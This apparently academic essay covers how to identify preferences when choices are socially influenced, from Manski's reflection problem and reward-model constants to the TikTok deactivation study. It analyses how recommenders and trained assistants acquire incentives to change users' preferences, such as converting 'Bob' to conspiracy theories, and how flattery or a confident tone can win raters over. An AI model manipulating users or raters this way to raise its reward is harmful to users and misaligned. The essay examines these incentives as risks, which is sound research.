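An engineer who adds other people's choices to a model's inputs still has to work out whether those choices influenced anyone. Friends often like the same songs without influencing each other, because people befriend others like themselves and hear the same radio stations. Manski (1993) called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to the problem of an observer who sees a person and her mirror image always move together but, not knowing how mirrors work, can't tell which one moves the other.

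Solving this problem would show the engineer what users will choose in each social environment, but not which environment they would rather be in.

### The reflection problem

A teenager may be more likely to drop out of school because many of her classmates do, which Manski calls an endogenous effect. Her classmates' family backgrounds may also affect her, whether or not the classmates drop out, which is a contextual effect. Or nobody may be influencing her, and she and her classmates just have similar abilities or the same bad teachers.

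The online game from earlier shows why these are hard to tell apart. Let $y_i$ be the hours a week that person $i$ plays and $z_i$ her number of free evenings, with $\bar y$ and $\bar z$ the averages in her group. Suppose

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta \bar y + \gamma \bar z + \eta z_i + u_i,$$

where $\beta$ is the endogenous effect, $\gamma$ is the contextual effect, and $u_i$ covers personal quirks that average out to zero in every group. Averaging over the group gives

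$$\bar y = \frac{\alpha + (\gamma + \eta)\bar z}{1-\beta},$$

and putting this back into the first equation gives

$$y_i = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + \frac{\gamma + \beta\eta}{1-\beta}\,\bar z + \eta z_i + u_i.$$

With data on enough groups, an engineer can estimate three numbers, the constant and the coefficients on $\bar z$ and $z_i$, but there are four unknowns.

Suppose the three numbers are 10, 1.5 and 1. They could arise because players copy each other, with $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0$. They could also arise if nobody copies anybody, with $\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, because people stay in more when their friends have free evenings, however those friends spend them. Both versions predict 16 hours for someone with three free evenings in a group that averages two. If a price cut raises everyone's $\alpha$ by one hour, however, average playing time rises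 by 2.5 hours in the first version and by one hour in the second. Shared circumstances could also produce the 1.5 without any influence, for instance if the groups with more free evenings also have faster internet connections.

In the 1991 working-paper version of the article, Manski rules out contextual effects and shared circumstances and finds that $\beta$ still can't be recovered unless average free evenings differ between groups and individual free evenings differ within them. If every group has the same average, $\bar z$ never varies, so its coefficient can't be estimated. If everyone within a group has the same number of free evenings, $z_i$ always equals $\bar z$, so only the sum of their coefficients can be estimated.

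The researcher also has to know whose behaviour each person responds to. For example, she might have data on students' achievement, ability and ethnicity. If she assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, Manski shows that the data will fit the hypothesis that achievement matches the group's and ability has no direct effect. If she assumes instead that they compare themselves with everyone of the same ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity can both affect achievement directly, the same data will fit the hypothesis that the group has no influence. An online platform has better information here, because it records which counts and which friends' posts it showed each user, but it usually doesn't know what a user's friends told her in person.

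### Friends of friends and randomised votes

The algebra above assumes that everyone in a group responds to the same average. In real networks, people have different friends, which can help identify why they play more. Suppose Cara influences Bob and Bob influences Ann, but Cara and Ann have never met. Cara gets an extra free evening and plays an hour more. If people copy each other's playing with $\beta = 0.6$, Bob plays 0.6 hours more and Ann plays 0.36 hours more. If people respond only to their friends' free evenings, Bob may still play more, but Ann won't, because Bob has no more free evenings than before. Ann's response therefore separates the two effects. Ata, Belloni and Candogan (2018), in *Latent Agents in Networks*, credit Bramoullé and colleagues and Blume and colleagues with showing that the reflection problem disappears when the network lacks a regular structure.

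This works only if Cara's free evening has no other connection with Ann's playing. It wouldn't work on a public holiday, for example, because Ann would have the evening off too.

Grodner, Kniesner and Bishop (2011) applied a similar idea to the working hours of American men in *Social Interactions in the Labor Market*. They defined a man's reference group by age, family structure and location, and used hours worked in neighbouring groups to isolate the influence of hours worked in his own. Their estimates imply that when wages rise by 10%, hours rise by 2.2%, of which 0.8 points are a direct response to the wage and 1.4 points come from men responding to each other, a social multiplier of 2.75. This split is valid only if neighbouring groups affect a man solely through his own group. A regional boom that gave everyone more work would break that condition and make social influence look stronger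 than it is.

Following people over time doesn't necessarily separate social influence from shared tastes, because friends' tastes may also change together. In *Dynamic Linear Economies with Social Interactions*, Özgür, Bisin and Bramoullé (2018) model people who want to conform, have habits, and think ahead. They show that conformity can't in general be distinguished from shared tastes, even using everything the model implies about behaviour over time. The two can be distinguished if tastes depend on observed characteristics whose values don't help predict the same characteristics after some fixed number of periods. Old values of those characteristics can then reveal influence, because they affected past behaviour but don't predict later tastes.

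Sometimes it isn't necessary to separate the effects. In Ata and colleagues' model, the seller knows what some customers bought and the prices they were offered, but doesn't know who influences whom and can't see other people's purchases of the product. If the influence is sparse enough, the seller can estimate how each customer's price affects every other customer's purchases, and set prices that earn almost as much as they could with full knowledge of the network. Ata and colleagues can ignore contextual effects because they assume that people respond to what their neighbours buy and not to what their neighbours pay.

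The most direct solution is to randomise what people see. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) did this on a social news site where users voted comments up or down. Of 101,281 comments posted over five months, 4,049 were randomly given a fake up-vote and 1,942 a fake down-vote when they were new. Since the choice was random, comments with a fake up-vote were on average no better than the others. Even so, the first viewer of such a comment was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them. The herding appeared for politics, culture and society, and business, but Muchnik and colleagues didn't detect it for economics, IT or general news.

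This is good evidence that a displayed score changes later ratings, but it's less clear how many people changed their opinion of a comment. Muchnik and colleagues found that both kinds of fake vote also made people more likely to vote. On a site where most votes are positive, higher turnout alone raises scores. If ten voters split seven to three, the score is 4. If two more people vote and the expected split stays the same, the expected score is 4.8, which is 20% higher although nobody thinks better of the comment. An engineer who trains on scores would have to model who votes as well as how they vote.

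### Conditional and unconditional preferences

Suppose the engineer has solved all of this. She has randomised the environment $S$, knows exactly how each user chooses in every version of it, and has found a utility function $U(x,S)$ that fits, where $x$ is what the user chooses. Now add any function $g(S)$ that depends only on the environment:

$$\tilde U(x,S) = U(x,S) + g(S).$$

For any two options $x$ and $x'$ available in the same environment,

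$$\tilde U(x,S) - \tilde U(x',S) = U(x,S) - U(x',S),$$

because $g(S)$ appears in both terms and cancels. The two functions therefore predict the same choices in every environment, however $g$ is chosen. Randomising $S$ doesn't help, since each person still chooses only between options within the environment she was assigned.

If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, $g$ is also the only thing they leave undetermined. For a reference option $x_0$, the choice probabilities determine every difference $U(x,S) - U(x_0,S)$. Any two functions that fit can therefore differ only by a function of the environment $S$, equal to the difference between the values they give $x_0$.

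For a small example, let someone decide whether to join a social media platform when few or many of her friends use it.

| Friends on the platform | Join, under $U$ | Stay out, under $U$ | Join, under $U+g$ | Stay out, under $U+g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Many | 6 | 2 | 1 | −3 |

Here $g$ is 0 when few friends use the platform and −5 when many do. Under both $U$ and $U+g$, staying out is better by 1 when few friends use it, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that she stays out. When many do, joining is better by 4, which gives a 98% chance that she joins. But under $U$ she is better off when many friends use the platform (6 rather than 4), while under $U+g$ she is better off when few do (4 rather than 1).

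Under both functions, a group of such people could also settle on either everyone joining or nobody joining. Watching the group move from one equilibrium to the other wouldn't reveal which is better for its members. In the earlier example, the $5 a woman loses for every hour her friends spend on a game is another $g(S)$, which is why it had no effect on how long she played.

Economists met this problem when estimating how much more money a larger family needs. Pollak and Wales (1979), in *Welfare Comparisons and Equivalence Scales*, distinguished a family's conditional preferences, which rank bundles of goods for a given family size, from its unconditional preferences, which rank combinations of goods and family size. Spending reveals only the conditional preferences. It can show that parents of three buy more milk than parents of two, but not whether they prefer having three children to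 having two. *The Influence of Household Composition on Household Expenditure Patterns* makes the related point that different theories used to estimate what children cost can fit the same spending equally well and imply quite different costs.

One option is to ask a narrower question. Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2006), in *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power*, ask how much income a woman living alone would need to reach the same material standard of living she had as a member of a couple. They compare the same person in two settings, using her own preferences over goods, and can estimate the answer from what couples and single people buy. The answer is useful for setting the size of a life insurance policy, but they deliberately leave out grief and anything else about being married or widowed that doesn't come from goods.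 They define the question so that $g$ doesn't matter. A platform could do the same by asking only how well it serves people given what their friends are doing, as long as nobody uses the answer to decide what their friends should be doing.

By the standard set out at the start, uniqueness fails here whenever a system can affect the environment, because two utility functions that fit all the feedback can imply opposite actions. The failure is limited, since the person in the example may know which situation she prefers and so have a single, stable utility function. But no amount of this type of data would let the engineer learn it.

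### The missing constant in a reward model

Bradley-Terry comparisons have the same gap, with the prompt in place of the environment. For each prompt, an engineer can add a separate constant to all the scores, and this constant is the counterpart of $g(S)$. It is harmless as long as the assistant only has to choose an answer to a given prompt.

Setting the average score for each prompt to zero stops being harmless when the system's behaviour affects which prompt comes next. Suppose one reply to a lonely user tends to lead to a question about how to contact an old friend, and another tends to lead to a request for more chat. Raters have compared two answers to each follow-up, and the fitted scores are 1 and −1 for the question about the friend, and 3 and −3 for the request for more chat. A system that adds up scores over the conversation will favour the reply that leads to more chat, because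 the best answer there scores 3 instead of 1. But raters never compared the two conversations, so adding 4 to both scores for the question about the friend fits their choices just as well and reverses the result.

A real reward model does give each prompt a particular level of scores. That level comes from the network's initial weights, the penalties on extreme scores, and what the model has generalised from other prompts, since the comparisons don't determine it.

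*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons of longer sequences of actions that begin in the same state but can end in different ones. It would help if raters of assistants similarly compared entire conversations that began with the same prompt and then diverged, because their choices would contain some information about where it's better to end up. The starting prompt would still have its own unknown constant.

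A listener can give a song four stars without comparing it with anything, but an engineer who uses her ratings without knowing how her standards change with $S$ has replaced one unknown function of $S$ with another. For example, she might rate an evening of music at four stars when her friends are there and at three when she's alone. Unless she uses the scale in the same way in both environments, these ratings don't show that she prefers company. She might grade an evening alone against other evenings alone, so the two ratings wouldn't be comparable.

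### When people choose their environment

People often choose their environments, as when they move house, leave a platform, switch to a different feed, or pay for a quiet carriage. Becker and Murphy designed their extended utility function partly for a family choosing a neighbourhood. Such choices do contain information about $g$, because $S$ differs between the two options, so $g$ no longer cancels.

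In the platform example, suppose the person could choose between a school where many of her friends would use the platform and an otherwise identical school where few would. If she picks the second, then $4 > 6 + g(\text{many})$, so her choice shows only that $g(\text{many})$ is below −2. If we also know that she would give up at most 3 units of utility to go there, then $4 - 3 = 6 + g(\text{many})$, so $g(\text{many})$ is exactly −5.

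But many choices that look like this are choices within an environment. When someone leaves a platform, her friends stay on it. She is comparing joining with staying out while many friends use it, so both options include $g(\text{many})$. In the table, she would need a payment worth 4 to leave, even if she wishes that nobody had ever joined. Choosing a feed changes more of her environment, since she can hide like counts or see fewer of her friends' posts, but it doesn't change what her friends do or what they talk about at lunch.

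Choices that do change the whole environment usually change other things too. A family that moves to a different neighbourhood also gets a different house, commute and school, so its choice shows only what it thinks of all of these together. The family may also know little about the new neighbourhood before living there. Many people can't afford to move, so staying reveals little about their preferences.

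In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) offered people a choice that the market doesn't. They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first on their own and then in two situations where their fellow students might deactivate it as well. The main samples had 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student accepted or rejected a series of offers, which narrowed her minimum payment to a $20 range for most values. A computer would then draw the actual payment at random, so asking for more than she needed couldn't raise the payment and might make her miss a deal she wanted.

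In the last situation, one randomly selected student would decide for all participating students at her university, including herself. Bursztyn and colleagues told students that the others would receive the payments they required, and let the deciding student state how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to stop.

| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivate alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
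| Deactivate after all other participating students have been asked to | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participating students deactivate, herself included | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who prefer that everyone deactivate, without payment | 60% | 46% |

Economists normally use the first row to measure how much a platform benefits its users. It compares using the platform with not using it while everyone else stays, so it leaves out $g$. The standard model handles this by setting a non-user's utility to zero however many other people use the product, as an engineer might set the average score for each prompt to zero. Bursztyn and colleagues drop that assumption. They write a person's utility as $u(1,X)$ when she uses the platform and $u(0,X)$ when she doesn't, where $X$ is the share of other people on it, and set only $u(0,0)$ to zero. For a free product, the value of deactivating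 alone is then $u(1,X) - u(0,X)$ and the value of the platform's existence is $u(1,X)$. Subtracting the first from the second gives an average $u(0,X)$ of about −$79 for TikTok and −$53 for Instagram, if everyone on campus deactivating approximates the platform not existing.

Students who didn't use the platforms had similar views. On average, they would pay $65 for others to deactivate TikTok and $39 for others to deactivate Instagram, though the Instagram sample included only 25 non-users. Users who explained why they stayed on a platform they would prefer didn't exist most often cited fear of missing out.

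The middle row of the table shows that students still wanted $39 to give up TikTok when the others had been asked to give it up too. Yet they would pay for everyone to stop. They seem to like being among the few who have it. If so, an agreement to quit together wouldn't be stable, since each student would be tempted to go back.

The size of these numbers is uncertain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may like the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. No campus-wide deactivation took place, because Bursztyn and colleagues never recruited the required two-thirds of students at any university. Participants in the Instagram survey had, on average, put the chance that it would happen at 45%. Students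 were therefore predicting how they would feel in a situation that none of them went on to experience. When asked hypothetically, only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok, while 60% would have had everyone on campus stop using it for four weeks.

General dislike of phones or technology companies probably doesn't explain the results. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 272 users of map apps, and on average these students wanted a substantial payment to have everyone lose the apps. The difference in scales between the questions probably doesn't explain the results either, although students could give a negative value only in the last question. Even if everyone who asked for no payment to deactivate alone had valued the platform at −$210, the average value of keeping an account would still be $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

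So we can learn something about $g$ by asking people about environments instead of options within them. A system trained on time spent, or even on what individual users would pay to keep their accounts, would have rated TikTok as good for most of these students. But asking about environments raises a new difficulty, because people can use different apps but have to share an environment, and 40% of the TikTok users did not want everyone to stop using it.

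### The interface as part of the environment

$S$ also includes the screen on which someone gives feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could change the preferences people express about sequences of actions without changing what those people want. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for every move and gained 1 for every coin and 50 for reaching the goal.

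Even someone who cares only about points has to decide whether to count just the points scored during a clip or also those still to come from where the vehicle ends up. Suppose that two clips each last three moves and start ten moves from the goal. In the first, the vehicle drives away from the goal and picks up two coins, scoring −1. In the second, it drives straight towards the goal and scores −3. The first clip is better by 2 if only the points scored during the clip count. However, it leaves the vehicle thirteen moves from the goal, with 37 points still to come, while the second leaves it seven moves away, with 43 to come. The second clip is ahead by 40 to 36 when those points are included.

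Most learning algorithms assume that people use the first rule. If raters who use the second rule prefer the second clip, such an algorithm will wrongly infer that driving towards the goal is worth more in itself than collecting coins in this game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to follow a particular rule:

- showing them the relevant totals for each clip;
- training them in the rule beforehand;
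- changing only the question that asked which clip they preferred.

The first two methods brought people's choices close to whichever rule the experimenters were aiming for. Changing the question had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant only for some rules in some settings. One of the rules people learned in training didn't carry over to a new game, possibly because they were tired.

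Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this as a way to improve the data, since people's choices will then match the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. That's a reasonable use of the result, but two companies could also ask the same people about the same clips and get different preferences because they showed them different screens. Telling people what their answers are for may also change those answers. The paper cites experiments in which people who believed that a system would learn from them sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

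In the driving game, the interface plausibly changed only how people expressed their preferences, because the experimenters had set the rewards. When people judge which of two answers is kinder or more helpful, there are no known rewards to compare their choices against. If rewording the question changes those choices, an engineer can't check whether people expressed the same preference differently or formed a new one while reading the question.

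## When the learning system itself changes preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set out to change how people answered. A recommender or assistant trained to get clicks or good ratings can change what its users want without anyone planning it, if users with different preferences would click more or rate it higher. The users' preferences are then endogenous, and the engineer has to decide whether the system should serve the preferences they had before, have now, or will end up with. The models of this process are theoretical and rest on particular assumptions about users, so only data on real users can show how often it happens.

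### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Computer scientists usually describe decisions over time with a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the system takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and the system receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The function $R$ never changes. The dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues instead has a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state $\theta$ that the person could be in, where $\theta$ covers anything that affects her judgments, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. A transition rule,

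$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

gives the probability of each new state of the world and of the person. Because $a_t$ appears in this rule, the system's actions can change the reward function that the person will use to judge its later actions.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist from the next step on. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original state.

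| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob's score | +100 | −100 |

Original Bob wouldn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he came to believe them, and converted Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing them. The best policy is never to show them according to original Bob's scores, and always to show them according to converted Bob's. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when, as here, no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

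Conspiracy theories may change what Bob believes rather than what he wants, and Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to treat a change of belief as a change in his reward function. But they define the reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from his answers, and current methods don't separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases. A DR-MDP therefore describes what a learning system has to deal with well, but a change in $R_\theta$ doesn't prove that anyone's preferences have changed.

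### Four ways to count Bob's rewards

A system that maximises current reward scores each action with the reward function Bob has when it acts. If $v_t(\theta)$ is the score that Bob in state $\theta$ would give to step $t$, the total over $H$ steps is

$$v_0(\theta_0) + v_1(\theta_1) + \dots + v_{H-1}(\theta_{H-1}).$$

The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still judges it by his original preferences. Each later one scores +100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

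Initial reward scores every step using $\theta_0$, Bob's original preferences, while final reward uses $\theta_H$, his preferences at the end. One-step reward scores only the next action, using Bob's current reward function. The table gives the totals over three steps if Bob starts in his original state, along with the training methods that Carroll and colleagues consider most similar.

| Reward | Always show | Never show | Similar training methods |
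|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 30 | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many visits |
| Initial | −300 | 30 | Learning a reward model once, then optimising it over long interactions |
| Final | 300 | 30 | Training on judgments that people make after seeing a whole clip or answer |
| One-step (first step only) | −100 | 10 | Recommenders that maximise only the next click |

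A system that maximises current reward can choose which version of Bob will judge what happens to him, so letting each version judge is less fair than it looks. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible cognitive states, where the system can cause a change from one to the other but can't reverse it. They prove that if the person's long-run average reward could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises current reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change. The person's opinion of the change beforehand makes no difference, because it affects the reward for only a few early steps.

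Final reward creates an even stronger incentive for influence. Converting Bob is worthwhile even if there is only one step, because once converted he rates that step +100 in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues put the usual training of assistants on comparisons in this category, treating each word or part of a word as a step. A rater reads a whole answer before judging it, so anything that wins her over as she reads, such as flattery or a confident tone, also raises the answer's score.

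Maximising initial reward protects Bob's original preferences only if the engineer learns his reward function before he is converted. If the engineer learned it afterwards, the system would keep him converted, and would convert him again if he recovered by chance. Maximising initial reward can also leave the system with an incentive to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step −10.

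A system that optimizes one-step reward leaves original Bob alone and keeps converted Bob converted, but it can still influence users in ways that take effect immediately. For example, clickbait gets more clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, and a system that ignores later effects will keep showing it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A longer horizon removes the incentive to show clickbait but creates an incentive to convert Bob.

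It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively optimises. Suppose a recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and engineers regularly retrain the prediction on new data. Each round of retraining evaluates the current policy and then improves on it, as some reinforcement learning algorithms do. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender would approach the policy that maximises watch time over whole sessions, although it never plans more than one recommendation at a time. Carroll and colleagues note that in practice predictions are noisy and users keep changing, so it's unclear how closely any deployed system follows this pattern.

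The matches in the table are loose as well. If a step is a whole answer rather than a piece of a word, the usual training of assistants resembles one-step reward instead of final reward. The matches also hold only if the system can identify the judge's cognitive state, people in the same state change in the same way, and training covers the states the system will meet later. The people who compare answers are often paid raters rather than users, and then the direct incentive is to influence the raters.

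### Why adding Bob's state does not settle it

Someone who shares Becker's view might reply that Bob has a single stable function that takes his cognitive state as an input. As with the sweet and healthy cakes, this leaves open which state's judgment should count. Original Bob scores seeing conspiracy theories in his original state at −100, and converted Bob scores the same event at +100. Using the judgment of whichever Bob is present gives exactly the current reward, which favors converting him.

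Deciding whose judgments count is enough to define a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the state includes the full history, any rule for scoring whole histories turns a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function.

The scores don't settle the question either. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same scores and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energised Diana scores them at +100 and −100, and would want the nudge even when tired. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would think it should nudge Diana, or would at least be less sure. But any formula that uses only the scores and transitions must treat the two cases alike. More information about how the change came about might distinguish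 them, but someone would still have to decide which kinds of change are legitimate.

Optimizing current reward also requires more information than comparisons can provide. Suppose we subtract 100 from both of converted Bob's scores, so that showing conspiracy theories is worth 0 to him and doing nothing is worth −200. He makes the same choices as before, because the gap is still 200. But three steps of conspiracy theories now add up to −100, against 30 for doing nothing, and converting him no longer gives a higher total over any horizon. The amount subtracted is another example of the unknown $g(S)$ discussed for families and social media, with Bob's cognitive state in place of the environment. Defending current reward requires assuming that Bob's scores before and after conversion are on the same scale and that they can meaningfully be added. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers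 and economists dispute both assumptions.

### Models that survive retraining

If users change, a natural response is to keep retraining the model on fresh data until the model stops changing. Researchers call a model that has reached this point performatively stable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2020 work by Perdomo and colleagues on models that change their own future data.

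Let $\mathcal{D}(M)$ be the data that users produce when a company deploys model $M$, and let $L(M;\mathcal{D})$ be the average error of $M$ on data $\mathcal{D}$. A model $M^*$ is performatively stable if

$$M^* \in \arg\min_M L\big(M;\ \mathcal{D}(M^*)\big).$$

The performatively optimal model, meaning the best model given its own effects, instead minimises $L(M;\mathcal{D}(M))$. An engineer checks for stability by comparing every alternative on the data that the current model produced, but to find the optimal model she would have to compare each alternative on the data that alternative would produce.

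Suppose a music service forecasts the share $q$ of listeners who will choose song A, and promotes the song more when the forecast is higher. Without promotion, 30% would choose it, and with a forecast of $q$, the share is $0.3 + 0.6q$. If the first forecast is 30%, then 48% choose A. Retraining raises the forecast to 48%, and 59% then choose A. Another round raises the share to 65%, and with repeated retraining it settles at 75%. At that point the forecast is correct and retraining no longer changes it, but 45 of the 75 percentage points are due to the promotion.

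The best forecast given its effects is different again. If the service measures squared error for each listener, the average error is

$$(0.3+0.6q)(1-q)^2 + (0.7-0.6q)\,q^2 = 0.3 - 0.2q^2.$$

The average squared error is about 0.19 at the stable forecast of 75% and 0.10 at a forecast of 100%. The 100% forecast is too high, since only 90% of listeners would then choose song A, but its error is lower because heavy promotion makes listeners easier to predict. Neither forecast matches the 30% who would have chosen the song without the service.

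In this example there is one stable model, so retraining at least leads to that model from any starting point. Bob's case has two stable models. If an engineer asks original Bob for his scores, builds a system that follows them, and later asks again, she will get the same scores. If she starts with converted Bob instead, his scores will also stay the same. A model's stability after retraining therefore shows that it fits the people now using it, but is no evidence that it matches the preferences people had before the company deployed it.

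### A generator and its users changing together

In October 2026, Wei and colleagues modeled what happens when retraining and changes in taste reinforce each other. In their model, developers retrain an image or text generator on outputs that users have picked out, for instance by reposting them. Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of the generator's output in round $t$ that consists of item $x$, such as a type of picture or a writing style. The unit vector $\varphi(x)$ describes the item's features, and the vector $w_t$ describes how much users like each feature. The item's reward is $r_t(x) = w_t \cdot \varphi(x)$.

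Users see $K$ outputs and keep one, choosing each with a probability proportional to $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$. The number $\tau$ measures how sharply they choose, and with $K=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A fraction $\eta$ of the next round's training data consists of the outputs users kept, and the rest is fixed reference data, such as real photographs, with shares $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$. The generator and the users then change according to

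$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

$H_t(x)$ is above 1 for items that users keep more often than they would by picking at random. When $K$ is very large, it equals $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$ divided by the average of that quantity over the generator's output. In the second rule, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is the average feature vector of the new output, and $\beta$ is the speed at which users' tastes move towards it. (Wei and colleagues also project $w_{t+1}$ onto vectors of length at most 1, but the average already meets this limit.)

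Suppose the generator produces only planes and cats, which have no features in common, in equal shares at first. Users give planes a weight of 0.6 and cats 0.4. Set $\tau=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, let $K$ be very large, and use no reference data, so that $\eta=1$. The share of planes rises from 50% to 73%, 89% and 97% in three rounds, and the users' weight on planes slowly follows. Eventually, the generator produces only planes and users like only planes. If the starting weights are swapped, the same happens with cats.

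Wei and colleagues prove that when $\eta=1$, every item has an equilibrium in which the generator produces only that item and users' tastes match its features exactly. Other equilibria can exist, such as an even split between planes and cats with equal weights, but a small lead for either would move the system away from that one. If an item's features differ from those of every other item, the generator and users converge to its equilibrium from nearby starting points. For items with nothing in common, with $\tau=5$ and very large $K$, the theorem guarantees this convergence if the item makes up more than 87.5% of the output and users' tastes are within 0.25 of its features. The planes took over from a much weaker position, so these conditions are stricter than necessary.

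Much of this depends on the second update rule. Nothing in it pulls users back to their original tastes, so the weight of those tastes in $w_t$ is $(1-\beta)^t$, which shrinks toward zero. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that AI writing assistants can shift people's opinions, but this doesn't show that a person's original tastes would eventually stop influencing her preferences altogether.

With enough reference data, only one equilibrium is left, and the generator and its users reach it from any starting point. The condition is

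$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}\big(2+e^{2\tau}\big), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

$L_p$ limits how much a change in the current output can affect what users keep, and $L_w$ limits how much a change in their tastes can affect it. If $\eta$ times the weighted sum of $L_p$ and $L_w$ in the condition is small enough, each round brings any two histories closer together.

This condition is very strict. At $\tau=5$, it requires $\eta$ to be below about $10^{-10}$, or roughly one user-selected item for every ten billion in the training data. Even at $\tau=1$, the limit is about 0.3%. But the condition is only sufficient, and in the example with planes and cats, with reference data split evenly between them, the true limit is about 29%. Near the even split, once tastes have adjusted, an extra percentage point of planes in the output adds 3.5 points to their share of what users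 keep. Only a fraction $\eta$ of that reaches the next generator, so there is a single equilibrium as long as $3.5\eta \le 1$. With $\eta=0.5$, there are two stable equilibria, with planes at about 73% or 27%.

### What the image and text experiments add

Wei and colleagues tested the theory by retraining real generators for simulated users whose tastes followed the second update rule. In the main experiments, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures per round in ten categories, and the simulated users kept 5,000, with $\tau=5$ and $\beta=0.01$. When users initially liked only planes, retraining only on the kept pictures raised planes from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially liked only cats, the generator moved towards cats instead. When real pictures made up 90% of each round's training data, all ten categories stayed close to 10% of the output, whether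 users initially liked planes or cats.

In similar experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, sports stories rose to over 90% of its news output within ten rounds when simulated users initially liked only sports. Reference data again reduced the concentration, though less neatly. Even when trained only on news split evenly among the four topics, GPT-2 didn't produce them in equal shares.

The experiments are good evidence that the first update rule roughly describes real generators, but weaker evidence about how preferences change. With $\beta=0.01$, users' starting tastes still make up $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, of their tastes after 20 rounds. In the runs with 90% real pictures, the two generators ended up alike, but one group of users still mostly liked planes and the other still mostly liked cats. These runs therefore show that the output converges, but not whether tastes would. The runs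 without real pictures also began with users who had opposite tastes, so they show a generator amplifying an existing taste rather than the same people acquiring different ones. Wei and colleagues also ran a version with $\beta=0.3$, in which tastes changed much faster. Planes took over there too, but more slowly, because users' tastes at first drifted towards the still varied output.

The runs with 90% real pictures lie far outside the theorem's limit of $10^{-10}$, so the theorem doesn't explain their success. Their success fits the calculation for two items, where 10% user-selected data is well within the true limit.

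Wei and colleagues propose using reference data to steer the outcome. In one experiment, users initially liked only planes, but the researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. They used a method that searches for the cheapest mix of reference data that meets this target. The resulting mix consisted almost entirely of those four categories, and after 20 rounds each made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output. Wei and colleagues note that the same method could remove content as easily as preserve it.

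This suggests a drawback for value learning, because users' original tastes have no effect on the single equilibrium. In the example of planes and cats with $\eta=0.1$, if 70% of the reference data is planes, the generator settles at about 73% planes, and users end up with a weight of 0.73 on planes and 0.27 on cats. If 70% of the data is cats, they end up with the reverse. A learner that measured users' tastes at either equilibrium would get a stable, unique and accurate answer, but that answer would mostly reflect the designer's choice of reference data. The problem is well-posed only after the designer has fixed that choice.

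### Recommendations among peers

Users also influence one another while a recommender influences them. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, combine the two in a model from September 2026. Each person $i$ has an opinion $x_i$ between −1 and 1, and the platform wants everyone at 1. It recommends an opinion $u$ to all of them, and in the next round each person's opinion is

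$$x_i(t+1) = a\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-a)\,u\,e^{-\alpha(u-x_i(t))^2}.$$

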